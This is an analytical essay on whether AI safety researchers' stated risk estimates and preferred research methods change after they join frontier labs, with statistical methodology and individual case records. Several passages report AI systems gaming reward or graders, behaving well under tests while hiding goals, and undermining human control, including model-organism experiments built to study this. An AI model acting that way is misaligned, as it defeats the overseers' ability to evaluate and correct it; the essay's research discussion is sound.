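A single average can hide an effect that changes over time, as Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025) show in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*. They studied American states that began to let one spouse divorce without the other's consent. A simple difference-in-differences estimate put the effect at −0.22 divorces per thousand people a year, too small to distinguish from zero. Their event study found a rise of around 0.3 for about seven years, followed by a fall to roughly 0.4 below the level expected without the reform. A researcher who joins a lab might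 likewise be guarded in her first year, while she learns what colleagues tolerate, and more candid later.

The measured change can depend heavily on the reference period. Suppose the comparison group's estimate stays at 30% throughout, while the joiners' estimate is 30% two years before hiring, 26% just before it and 25% a year after. The joiners' estimate falls by 1 point when measured from the last half-year before hiring, but by 5 points when measured from two years before. Economists often use the last period before the event, which would be a poor choice here because joiners may already have changed their statements while seeking the job. A reference period between one and two years before hiring would be safer, since few people spend that long trying to get hired by an employer.

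### When joiners' views were already moving

Everything above rests on the parallel-trends assumption that if the joiners had stayed outside the labs, their views would have changed on average by as much as the comparison group's did. The two groups can start at different levels. If joiners were already 10 points less worried before joining, the subtraction would still work as long as the gap would have stayed at 10 points had they not joined.

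The parallel trends assumption fails if people join because their views are already changing. In the worked example, perhaps the joiners had been growing steadily more hopeful and would have reached 22% at their old universities. The 3-point difference would then be real, but the lab would not have caused it. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) gives a general condition for avoiding this problem, which is that the factors behind people's decision to join must not predict how their views would have changed if they hadn't joined. Without any assumption about why researchers join labs, parallel trends can be guaranteed only if every individual's views would have changed by exactly the same amount.

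The comparison can also mislead when someone joins a lab after a temporary change in their views. *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (2022) concludes that parallel trends will probably fail whenever people's decisions depend on their past outcomes. In the textbook case, people tend to enrol in job training after a bad year. Their earnings would have recovered anyway, but the training appears to have raised them. Similarly, suppose that Ruth usually puts the risk at 30%, but some encouraging results lowered her estimate to 20%, and she applied to a lab while she felt hopeful. A year later she is back at 30%, and the job seems to have made her more worried.

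Matching her with an outsider who also said 20% that year may pair two people whose usual views differ, because the outsider may always say 20%. *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* (2026) shows that matching on the latest outcome leaves this kind of difference in place and gives biased estimates even in a simple simulation. Matching on several years of statements should work better because it comes closer to each person's usual view.

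Ghanem and colleagues offer a way to estimate the part of the error that arises if views tend to drift back towards the average. This bias equals the rate of drift multiplied by the gap between the groups at the start. Suppose a fifth of any gap closes by itself between the two periods, and joiners start 10 points below outsiders. Joiners would then seem to grow 2 points more worried even if the job had no effect. If the groups start level, this bias is zero. The team also checked difference-in-differences against a randomised experiment on job training. The method was badly off without adjustment for participants' characteristics, and adjustment reduced the error.

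An event study can partly check the assumption that joiners' and outsiders' statements would have followed parallel trends if the joiners had not been hired. Miller's *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models* compares the estimates for the periods before the event to a placebo test, since an event should have no effect before it happens. If the two groups' statements were already diverging two years before hiring, something other than the job was probably responsible. A gap that opens only in the last six months before hiring is harder to interpret, because joiners may have been adjusting their statements to get hired or may have sincerely changed their minds.

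Finding no trend in researchers' statements before they were hired is weaker evidence than it seems that joining a lab caused a later change. In *Pre-test with Caution*, Roth examined 12 papers from leading economics journals to see how large a pre-existing trend the usual test could miss. In the worst case, a trend that the test would catch only half the time produced a bias larger than the effect the paper had reported. The bias can be even larger in studies that pass the test, partly because a chance fluctuation in the reference period that hides the earlier trend can also exaggerate the later effect. A study of a few dozen researchers with patchy records would have a much weaker test than those 12 papers had.

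### What a few dozen joiners can reveal

Comparing one researcher who joined a lab with one who didn't shows almost nothing, since either person's estimates might have changed for unrelated reasons. Abadie and colleagues make the same point about comparing two states. Thirty pairs are better, but how much better depends on how much people's estimates fluctuate.

Suppose the study has 30 joiners and 30 outsiders, and the changes within each group have a standard deviation of 12 points. The 12-point figure is a guess, but a plausible one if other people's numbers are as loose as Paul Christiano said his were. The standard error of the difference-in-differences estimate is then 12 × √(1/30 + 1/30), or about 3.1 points. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the true effect must be about 8.7 points, or 2.8 times the standard error.

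The 3-point difference in the worked example is far too small for this study to detect. It would have about a 16% chance of reaching significance, and its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −9 to +3, so the job might have softened the joiners a great deal or made them slightly more worried. Detecting 3 points reliably would take about 250 people in each group, but there were only about 600 full-time technical safety researchers worldwide in 2025.

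Adding outsiders would make the comparison slightly more sensitive. With 120 of them and the same 30 joiners, the smallest detectable effect would fall from 8.7 points to 6.9, but no number of outsiders could bring it below about 6. Better measurement would help more. If everyone answered the same question every six months, and this halved the standard deviation to 6 points, a study of 30 pairs could detect an effect of 4.3 points, and a study of 63 pairs could detect one of 3.

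A single joiner who goes from 60% to 10% lowers the mean of 30 joiners by 1.7 points, more than half of the effect in the example. The study should therefore also count how many joiners softened more than their matched outsider, because that count is less sensitive to one person's large change. If 21 of 30 did, that would be fairly good evidence of a difference, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

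A study of a few dozen joiners could therefore detect a large shift of about 10 points, or a smaller one that nearly all of them shared. It could not show that lab jobs have no effect, because a null result would be compatible with a fall of several points. It also could not support a ranking of the labs, because with 10 joiners from each company and the same spread of 12 points, it could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more between two labs.

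## What do individual records of stated risk show?

Without such a study, the best evidence is what particular people have said over the years. Observers often cite the risk estimates of Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano, Joe Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky. Their figures range from 4% to 80%, and some appear to have changed a great deal, in large part because they were answering different questions.

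### When can two figures be compared?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He also broadly accepted an estimate by his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover, if it happened, would have about a 25% chance of ending in human extinction. The chance of both is

0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875

or about 9%. Shlegeris could therefore tell one interviewer 35% and another 9% on the same afternoon, and both answers would be true to his beliefs. If he had joined a frontier lab between the two interviews, somebody comparing them might well report that the job had cut his p(doom) by three-quarters.

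The two figures also have different time horizons. The 9% is the chance that an AI takeover happens within ten years and extinction follows at some point, possibly decades later. The chance of extinction by this route within the ten years is presumably lower.

A single speaker's risk estimate can depend heavily on which events count as "doom". On *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, by Shlegeris and Greenblatt, Shlegeris asked Greenblatt for his p(doom). Greenblatt gave 35% for a takeover by misaligned AI and 50% for any catastrophe that destroys much of the future's value, which includes people using AI to seize power. He left out takeovers by an AI that then behaves reasonably. An anonymous member of a major lab's alignment team gave an even wider spread in AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*. This researcher put the chance that AI causes human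 extinction by 2100 at 25% and the chance that it permanently disempowers humanity by the same date at 85%, so the 60-point gap comes entirely from the difference between the two events.

Deadlines make estimates from different years hard to compare, even when the event stays the same. Ruth, the imaginary researcher, put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 30% in 2024 and 20% in 2026. If she had spread her original 30% evenly over the 26 years, two uneventful years would have lowered it to about 28% without any change in her outlook. Phrases like "within the next decade" have the opposite problem, because the decade ends later each time somebody uses them.

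Converting a risk estimate from one period to another requires an assumption about when the danger is greatest. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) put the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. The two figures are consistent if the second and third years each carry a risk of about 6%, but they don't determine the ten-year risk. If every three-year period carried a 15% risk, the ten-year risk would be about 42%. If nearly all the danger falls in the few years when AI overtakes people, it could be barely above 15%. A longer period never carries less risk than a shorter one inside it, so somebody who says 15% within three years, and a week later says 10% within ten for the same event, has lowered her estimate.

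A stated probability can depend as much on its conditions as on its deadline. In April 2023 Christiano, in *My views on “doom”*, gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over. In the discussion below the post, he said the figure would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it. He called this conditional question seriously ambiguous, because companies have their own reasons to want AI that behaves, so it is hard to say what "no effort" would mean. If a researcher gives a conditional figure and later a lower unconditional one, the difference is therefore not evidence that they changed their mind.

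Researchers also distinguish a person's own judgement of the arguments from a judgement adjusted for what other thoughtful people believe. The distinction matters particularly for people who join labs, because their colleagues change. Suppose Ruth's own reasoning always leads her to 30%, and she reports the average of that and her colleagues' typical view. At the university, her colleagues also say 30%, so she reports 30%. At the lab, they say 10%, so she reports 20%. Her published figure has fallen by ten percentage points although she hasn't reconsidered any argument, and a study that recorded only her personal judgement would show no change.

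People usually call the second kind of estimate "all-things-considered", but they use the phrase inconsistently. Christiano applied it to his figures in both 2023 and 2026. In 2023 he explained that he meant his figures took into account people's efforts to prevent a catastrophe, which is a condition on the estimate and has little to do with deference.

Many statements of risk give only a lower bound. Someone who says "over 10%" could believe 11% or 80%, and "double-digit" covers everything from 10% to 99%. Two such statements show a change in a person's estimate only if no single number fits both.

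The last obstacle is that a person's estimates can vary from day to day. Christiano wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and that readers should treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. The higher and lower figures each differ from 50% by a factor of about two in odds. If his other estimates vary as much, a stated 15% could have been anything from 8% to 26% on another day.

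### Evan Hubinger

The earliest figure for Hubinger comes from the forum list of worried insiders, whose contributor wrote that Hubinger had been at 80% about a year before. Someone else in the exchange mentioned OpenAI's commitment of 20% of its resources to "superalignment" research, which was announced in July 2023, so the 80% dates from the middle of 2022 at the earliest. Hubinger moved to Anthropic around the start of 2023 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. It is unclear whether the 80% estimate came shortly before or shortly after that move.

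It is also second-hand, and the contributor did not specify an event, a deadline or where Hubinger had said it.

The next figure is from September 2026, when he estimated a chance of over 10% that humans would go extinct within a decade. By then he was leading Anthropic's Alignment Science team, and he gave the figure while backing Jacob Coxon's resignation post. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

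He could have said 80% and then, after three and a half years at Anthropic, "over 10%" without changing his mind. Suppose the 80% referred to AI taking control of the world at any time. If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, as Greenblatt estimated, the chance of extinction is 20%. The chance of extinction within ten years would be lower, perhaps 15%, which is "over 10%". Even if the 80% referred to extinction, and he still believed it, "over 10%" would be literally true, though an odd way to put it.

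Hubinger's estimate may also have fallen a lot. If he meant in 2022 that there was an 80% chance of everyone dying within ten years, and now thinks the chance is 12%, he has become far less worried. The record contains no comparable estimates, so we can't tell which of these cases is true. Hubinger could probably settle the matter by saying what he meant by the earlier number and giving his current estimate for the same thing.

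His remarks without numbers are easier to interpret. He wrote that he and others earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and he said publicly that his employer lacked a plan to prevent it. His private estimate may have changed, but he was still making grave statements about risk after several years at a lab. This is weak evidence of how a junior colleague would behave, since the leader of a well-known team may have more freedom to speak.

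### Paul Christiano

Christiano has the longest record, and he has been both inside and outside a lab. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, he led alignment research at the company from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked on testing AI models for the United States government. In September 2026 he joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. His main estimates are these:

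| Date | Position | Figure | Event | Time limit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | OpenAI | about 10% | expected loss of the future's value through failure to align AI | none |
| December 2021 | Alignment Research Center | 10–20% | expected loss of human potential | none |
| April 2023 | Alignment Research Center | 22% | AI takeover | nearly all of it within ten years of powerful AI |
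| April 2023 | Alignment Research Center | 46% | humanity irreversibly damages its future | within ten years of powerful AI |
| September 2026 | joining the OpenAI Foundation board | 4% and 15% | catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | one year and three years |
| November 2026 | OpenAI Foundation board | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takeover | one year |
| November 2026 | OpenAI Foundation board | near 50% | AI takeover | three years, if labs take no proactive steps |

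Paul Christiano's figures of 10% in 2019 and 46% in 2023 don't show that his p(doom) more than quadrupled after he left OpenAI, because the 2019 figure was much narrower than p(doom). In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he first spoke of "like 10% doominess", meaning an expected loss of value. He was counting only cases where people try to build an AI that does what they want, but the AI isn't even trying to do so. His figure excluded most of the other things people fear from AI. It also excluded the danger that a well-behaved AI might later build a badly behaved one, which he regarded as the first AI's problem to solve.

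In the 2023 post, his 22% probability of takeover consists of 15% for AI systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that those AIs go on to build. Only the 15% corresponds to the question he answered in 2019.

The probability of a bad outcome also differs from the expected loss when the outcome would destroy only part of the future's value. In 2019 Christiano thought that even an unaligned AI would probably not be that bad. If he supposed that a takeover would destroy two-thirds of the future's value, a 15% chance of takeover would produce an expected loss of 10%, the figure he gave at OpenAI. The two-thirds figure is hypothetical, but it shows that both numbers could easily come from the same beliefs.

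In December 2021, some months after leaving OpenAI, he used nearly the same measure when he told Filan (2021) that the expected loss of human potential was 10–20%. If working at OpenAI had been holding down his public estimate, one might expect it to jump after he left. The change from 10% to 10–20% is smaller than the fluctuation he described in his own estimates. He had also admitted in the 2019 interview that he sometimes anchored on numbers he had given before.

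Christiano doesn't seem to have left OpenAI in alarm, either. He explained in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in 2021, that he mainly wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical research. There is no clear figure for his view of the risk before he joined OpenAI in 2017. In a 2016 post that a reader quoted years later, he was extremely unhappy about "a significant risk of trouble" but thought things would probably be OK. Someone who put the risk at anywhere from roughly 10% to 25% might say that.

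Christiano's 2023 numbers confused even attentive readers. One commenter, whose own estimate was 80–90%, had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than 50% and was surprised by the 46%. Others drew diagrams to work out how the percentages overlapped, and *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* collected several. Another reader pointed out that his 11% for most humans dying because of a takeover might have a ten-year limit that the 22% for takeover lacked, so dividing one by the other could mislead. Christiano replied that his views weren't precise enough for the distinction to matter. Readers can mix up these figures even in a post written to clear up the confusion, so a coder working from a passing remark on a podcast will sometimes do so too.

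The change between 2023 and 2026 is more substantial. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano gave a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If a takeover was about 22% likely once such AI existed, he would have put the chance of a takeover by 2030 at

0.15 × 0.22 = 0.033

or roughly 3%. In September 2026 he gave 15% for loss of control by September 2029, a slightly earlier deadline. Both calculations are rough, and "loss of control" may be a little broader than "takeover". But for his view to have stayed the same, he would have had to think in 2023 that almost any AI arriving by 2030 would take over, which is hard to square with the rest of what he wrote.

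So his estimate of near-term risk rose, probably by a factor of four or five. His estimate of the total risk may not have risen, since a 15% chance within three years is compatible with 22% overall if he now expects most of the danger to come soon. He wrote in the statement that he "now" saw a meaningful risk in the very near term because of the recent pace of progress and the continued difficulty of alignment. He also cited public evidence from recent incidents that training AI agents to maximise reward can lead them to undermine human control. In 2019 he had told AI Impacts that seeing an AI behave well only to gain people's trust and betray it later would make him more pessimistic. It is more believable that the incidents changed his view because he had named that kind of evidence seven years in advance.

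The rise also came before or as he took up his board seat, so the position can't easily explain it. His role differs from that of a researcher who joins a lab's staff. He sits on the nonprofit's board, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, and said he held no OpenAI equity.

Two months later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This is compatible with his 4% estimate from September if he meant the ratio, since 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. (By subtraction, 4% is closer to 1%.) People who think in orders of magnitude, as researchers discussing small risks often do, would normally mean the ratio. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, makes the remark sound like a point estimate, which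 would suggest that his estimate had more than doubled since September.

A real increase is still plausible. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. Christiano also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. Alternatively, he may have been more guarded in September. Readers of the board statement disagreed about whether he had softened his tone because he was becoming a director, though one still thought the statement was stark by his earlier standards. In November he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. One guarded written estimate and one loose spoken comparison are not enough to separate these explanations.

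He also gave a much larger figure that autumn, of about 50%. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports it with a three-year limit and the condition that the labs take no proactive steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, similarly summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. The proper comparison is with 2023, when he also said about 50% for a world that made no effort to avoid takeover. Comparing it with September's 15% over three years would wrongly suggest that his estimate had tripled within weeks of joining the board. The 2023 figure is the same, but its conditions differ somewhat and it had no three-year limit. This again fits with him thinking that the risk is closer but not necessarily larger.

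His stated near-term risk rose overall between 2023 and 2026, but it did not clearly change when his connection with OpenAI began or ended. At the time of the November interview, he was urging developers, including OpenAI, to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft.

### Joe Carlsmith

Carlsmith's record contains the cleanest comparison of the four, and it predates his lab job by several years. In April 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy, he published *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. It estimates the probability that, by 2070, power-seeking AI systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and that this will amount to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith divided the question into six steps, beginning with whether anyone will be able to build such systems affordably by then. He estimated the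 probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied the six numbers to get about 5%.

In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%. The note referred explicitly to his earlier number and concerned the same event and deadline. He had at least doubled his estimate, and no frontier lab employed him at the time.

An estimate made by multiplying six probabilities can double without a large change in any of them. If each probability rises by 12%, for example from 50% to 56%, the product roughly doubles, because 1.12⁶ is about 2. Carlsmith might have become slightly more pessimistic about every step or much more pessimistic about one.

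A commenter on the draft had argued that the method was at fault because dividing an outcome into many stages can produce too low a number. People hesitate to call any stage nearly certain, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome. The commenter also worried that members of the effective altruism movement, to which many safety researchers belong, habitually understated AI risk in public. According to the commenter's private correspondence in 2017, more than 80% of specialists in the field put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. If that habit affected the report, part of the later rise could reflect greater candour. An estimate that a researcher gave before joining a lab isn't necessarily frank, which matters when a later one looks suspicious by comparison.

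His next estimate, given in November 2025 as he was leaving for Anthropic, was "double-digit". It has no deadline, whereas the report's estimate ran to 2070, and it may include catastrophes that do not depend on AI seeking power. Both statements are consistent with his estimate staying at 12% or rising from 12% to 40%. He said he had grown more pessimistic while working through a plan for building superintelligence safely, which suggests that his estimate rose, but he did not say by how much.

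All of this evidence dates from before he joined Anthropic, so it can't show the effect of working there. His estimate of the risk rose from 2021 to 2022 and probably rose somewhat further by the time he left his previous job. A study that started from 2021 would therefore find that he had become more worried and might wrongly attribute the change to Anthropic. If he published a new estimate of the risk of disempowerment by 2070, it would be directly comparable with both earlier ones.

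His statements on slowing AI down also provide a baseline. As he left Open Philanthropy, he wrote that the benefits of superintelligence did not justify the risk of building it with current knowledge. He supported worldwide restraint, with coordination and enforcement, until people understood far better how to build it safely. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, though he was not confident that it would.

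In the comments, a reader asked Carlsmith why he had not signed a public statement calling for superintelligence to be banned until there was broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. He replied that the condition about public support had held him up. He wanted to work out what kind of public support a safe technology should need before it could go ahead, and said he might still sign.

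Someone could later use those answers to check whether he still favours enforced restraint, under what conditions, and whether he still thinks Anthropic might have to withdraw. He had kept the right to publish on such questions without the company's approval, so a change in his views would be easier to interpret than one from somebody whose employer reviews every draft. His decision not to sign is weak evidence that Anthropic had already influenced him, because he gave his reason around the time he joined and some of the labs' existing employees had signed.

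### Holden Karnofsky

Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. His best-known estimate since joining comes from an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded that July. According to the episode's written summary, he puts the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50, even if humanity remains reckless.

This is the summary's wording, and tracing it back leaves several things unclear. The estimate has no deadline. It is also conditional on recklessness, so his unconditional estimate could be more hopeful if he expects people to become more careful. "Going well" is also a demanding standard. It would presumably exclude a future in which nobody dies but a few people use AI to seize permanent power, so the other 50% can't be read as his chance of extinction or even of takeover.

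In the conversation, he sounded gloomy about how people were behaving but fairly hopeful about the outcome. He rated humanity's handling of AI as probably close to 0 out of 10. But he thought modest precautions might be enough to get useful work from AIs of roughly human ability. A few months of their labour could then amount to millions of person-years of research, some of it on how to make the next generation safe.

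He called this possibility "success without dignity", the title of an essay he published in March 2023, about two years before he joined Anthropic. The main reason for his hopefulness therefore predates the job, but it is unclear how much weight he gave it then. Without an earlier estimate of the chance that a reckless world goes well, we can't tell whether 50/50 is a rise or a fall.

Karnofsky did report changing his mind about whether a company could compete at the frontier while giving priority to safety. He told Wiblin that he had been unsure a few years earlier, but that by 2025 he thought Anthropic was doing both, though this might not last. This is the closest any of the four records comes to showing movement towards an employer's view, but it concerns Anthropic's conduct, which someone could come to admire without thinking catastrophe any less likely.

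Karnofsky's hiring date is also an unusually poor dividing line between "before" and "after." He is married to Anthropic's president, who co-founded the company, so he had a large financial and personal interest in its success long before he worked there. He said that people would rightly not see him as neutral wherever he went, and that this made the decision to join easier. Comparing his statements from 2024 and 2026 would measure at most the additional effect of becoming an employee. A study of the lab's broader influence on him would need a "before" period that ended before 2021, when Anthropic was founded, and much of the debate about AI risk has changed since then.

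### Why four cases cannot give a rate

None of the four researchers clearly became less worried after joining a lab, but their records can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because none includes answers to the same question from before and after joining. Hubinger's two figures may refer to different events, Carlsmith made both of his comparable estimates before he took the job, and Karnofsky's earlier number is missing. Christiano gave his clearest figures while he was between positions at OpenAI or just returning.

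Even with better records, four people would be too few to rule out a fall in stated risk among most joiners. Suppose all four had been chosen at random from the full list of joiners, had answered an identical question on both occasions, and had not lowered their figures. If 53% of all joiners had lowered theirs, a random sample of four would still include nobody who had done so about one time in twenty (0.47 to the fourth power is roughly 0.05), which is the usual cut-off for ruling a possibility out.

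These people are not a random sample. Each is well known partly because he is willing to state risks in public and can attract attention when he does. He loses less by annoying an employer because he could easily find other work, and his audience would notice if he went quiet. A researcher two years out of graduate school has neither those job prospects nor that audience. A collection of famous estimates also can't include people who never gave a number, or who gave one on a blog and dropped the subject after being hired.

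There is no comparison group here either, so nobody can tell whether Christiano's estimate of near-term risk rose more or less than the estimates of researchers with no connection to OpenAI.

The four cases still rule out the extreme claim that researchers who join a frontier lab always stop saying in public that AI might kill everyone, since Hubinger did not stop. They also suggest an easy way to get better evidence. Before starting a lab job, a researcher could write down an event, a deadline, the precautions she expects and her probability for the event, then update that probability every year. Carlsmith had already defined his question, so his 2022 revision took only one sentence.

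## Do researchers favour different methods after joining?

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree about research methods. When Evan Hubinger published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025, a reader disputed much of his case for worry but found his list of research directions reasonable. Jobs also affect researchers' methods more directly than their risk estimates, because managers assign projects.

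### What people work on and what they recommend

Suppose Ruth proved theorems about AI agents at her university, then joined a lab that put her on a team testing new models for dangerous abilities. Within a year, all her papers are about tests. Asked on a podcast which approach is most likely to prevent a catastrophe, she may still say theory. A count of her papers by topic would show a complete change even though her stated opinion had stayed the same. She could also have lost faith in theorems while still at the university and kept proving them until her grant ran out.

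The work a researcher does and the method she endorses should be recorded separately, though each affects the other. People choose jobs partly for the projects. A researcher who had spent three years building tests would also be good at it, and would have some reason to believe that tests matter.

Endorsements can also change because advice about what the next researcher should study depends on how many people already study it. If 200 people study one method and five study another, a researcher can start recommending the second without thinking any less of the first.

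Four researchers have left enough dated statements to compare.

| Researcher | Lab job | Earlier approach | Later approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind by November 2023 | mathematical theory of how AI agents seek power, to mid-2022 | experiments on trained networks, from January 2023 |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic from around the start of 2023 | theory of how training could produce an AI with its own goals, 2019 | experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, endorsed in 2025 |
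| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind by 2024 | trying to understand a whole network | using partial understanding for practical tasks, from mid-2024 |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, then Anthropic from 2024 | building an AI that does alignment research, 2023 | the same, 2026 |

A change in the methods a researcher favours would look most like the employer's influence if it came after the hire, followed no public evidence and matched a plan the employer had already announced. It also helps to know whether the change needed resources that only a lab has.

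### Alex Turner changed course before joining

Much of the older theory of AI risk concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high numerical reward. Many people argued that a capable enough system trained this way would come to want the reward itself and might seize control of its source. Turner worked within a similar framework as a doctoral student and proved that, under certain conditions, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to seek power.

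He then turned against the framework. In September 2021 he told Filan that maximising an objective seemed "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want in a very powerful AI. In a 2022 essay he argued that reward shapes a system without automatically becoming its goal. If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the presses strengthen the processes that led the robot to the bin. Those processes are probably about rubbish, not the button.

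Turner then argued against a common plan for alignment, which is to write down what people want as a precise objective, train an AI on it, and make the AI care about nothing else. He did postdoctoral research at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), whose *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarises his argument that every step adds a needless difficulty or assumption.

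Late in 2022 he gave up theory for experiments. He later explained that AI was moving quickly, that he wanted to have a concrete effect, and that arguing on the forum LessWrong had worn him out. The researcher Andrew Critch had also persuaded him that people accept a theory more readily from someone who has used it to do something they can't.

Turner then popularised steering vectors. A neural network produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes an input. Turner's team recorded a language model's activations for the word "Love", subtracted its activations for "Hate", and added the difference back in while the model was writing something else. This made the text more positive without retraining the model. *Alex Turner*, a profile by MATS, the training programme where he mentors, lists this work and an earlier experiment on a network that solves mazes.

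He objected to the older arguments one to two years before he joined DeepMind, and turned to experiments about ten months before. Ten months is short enough that he may already have been thinking about a lab job. But his experiments used a small maze network and GPT-2-XL, an old model that anyone can download, so he didn't need a lab to run them.

At DeepMind he kept experimenting, now on Google's own models. He and a colleague tried and failed to raise Gemini's benchmark scores with steering vectors. Later he worked on training a model to answer a question the same way whether or not the prompt contains an irrelevant cue, such as the user's opinion. The job gave him a frontier model to train, but he had already chosen his general approach before he joined.

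His opinion about reward shifted somewhat after he joined, though he kept his central claim. In 2022 he assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in its training. By 2025 he accepted that this was wrong for language models, which have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and he considered reward-seeking more likely than he had before.

Published experiments now bear on that claim. OpenAI asked a partly trained model for a random odd number, but a seemingly stray block of text showed that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and returned 4. This is a single example from an unfinished model, and Turner never said that a system could not learn to seek reward. But anyone could reasonably become more worried after reading it, wherever they worked.

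In his essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner attributes his 2026 resignation to Google's deal with the Pentagon, which he said placed no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. His resignation was therefore not a judgement on DeepMind's methods either.

### Evan Hubinger kept the question and changed the method

In 2019 Hubinger and several co-authors described a danger now often called learned optimisation. Training searches for a system that scores well, and it may find one that itself pursues a goal, possibly a different goal from the one the trainers intended. Such a system could protect its goal by behaving well during training, then pursue it afterwards. Hubinger and his co-authors had to study this largely in theory, because the language models of the time were far too weak to deceive anyone deliberately.

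At Anthropic he became a leading advocate of model organisms, a term from biology, where researchers study fruit flies to learn about other animals. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes the AI version as a toy environment in which researchers deliberately produce misbehaviour, see how hard that is to do, and test remedies. Because the researchers created the flaw themselves, they can tell whether a test has found it.

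In one experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model on invented documents about AI systems that exploit flaws in the software scoring their answers. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws described, and it began to exploit the others too. Four teams investigated the model without being told any of this, and most worked out what it was doing.

Hubinger's move to Anthropic could easily have caused his switch from theory to experiment, since the switch came afterwards and Anthropic had models to experiment on. But his research question stayed much the same. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he worries most that companies will train AI to pursue goals over long periods, for example by running a business, and so select for systems that seek power and hide their aims. He traces that worry to the 2019 work. He wants the next model organisms to reproduce the problem,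 because the flaws in the models studied so far are easy to detect.

Anthropic's resources probably gave him a head start, but the method doesn't require working at a frontier lab. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the score-exploiting model and its training data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), so a university group with enough computing power can now practise the method on it.

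Hubinger's list of promising methods begins with interpretability, which his employer, Anthropic, had championed for years. *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) set out the company's long-term hopes for the field, and Amodei has called understanding how models think "a task of overriding importance". Hubinger also wrote the first version of the list for colleagues at Anthropic, so he had good reason to emphasise work they could do.

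The match means less than it seems to, because his list has nine entries and almost any safety team would find its own plan among them. The entries include scalable oversight (using AI to help people check the work of an AI more capable than they are), training models to report their own intentions honestly, and control (limiting the damage a model could do even if it were hostile).

Hubinger's reason for favouring interpretability also follows from his old concern about deception. As models improve, they get better at behaving well when they suspect a test. He sees no similar reason for them to get better at doing this without thinking about the test, so a researcher who can read their internal activity might detect that thought. Someone who had stayed at MIRI could have reached the same method by the same argument, although it is impossible to say whether he would have.

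### Neel Nanda changed strategy inside DeepMind

Nanda's main change, unlike Turner's, came when he was already leading a lab team. He entered mechanistic interpretability around 2020 or 2021 and worked at Anthropic under Chris Olah, one of the field's founders. He told 80,000 Hours that he had hoped researchers might come to understand everything important inside a model. He was encouraged early on when he examined the numbers inside a small network trained to do a simple kind of arithmetic and found that it had learned an unexpected method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves.

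His team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will represent one recognisable concept, such as a city or a lie. The rewritten version always loses some information, and much of the team's effort went into reducing that loss.

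*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published around the start of December 2025, calls this a tactical mistake. Nobody knew how small the loss had to be for the dictionary to be useful. The team learned more by trying the dictionaries on real tasks. For instance, it had predicted that the dictionaries would make better probes. A probe is a simple statistical test for one thing in a model's activations, such as signs that a request is harmful. The team expected the new probes to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

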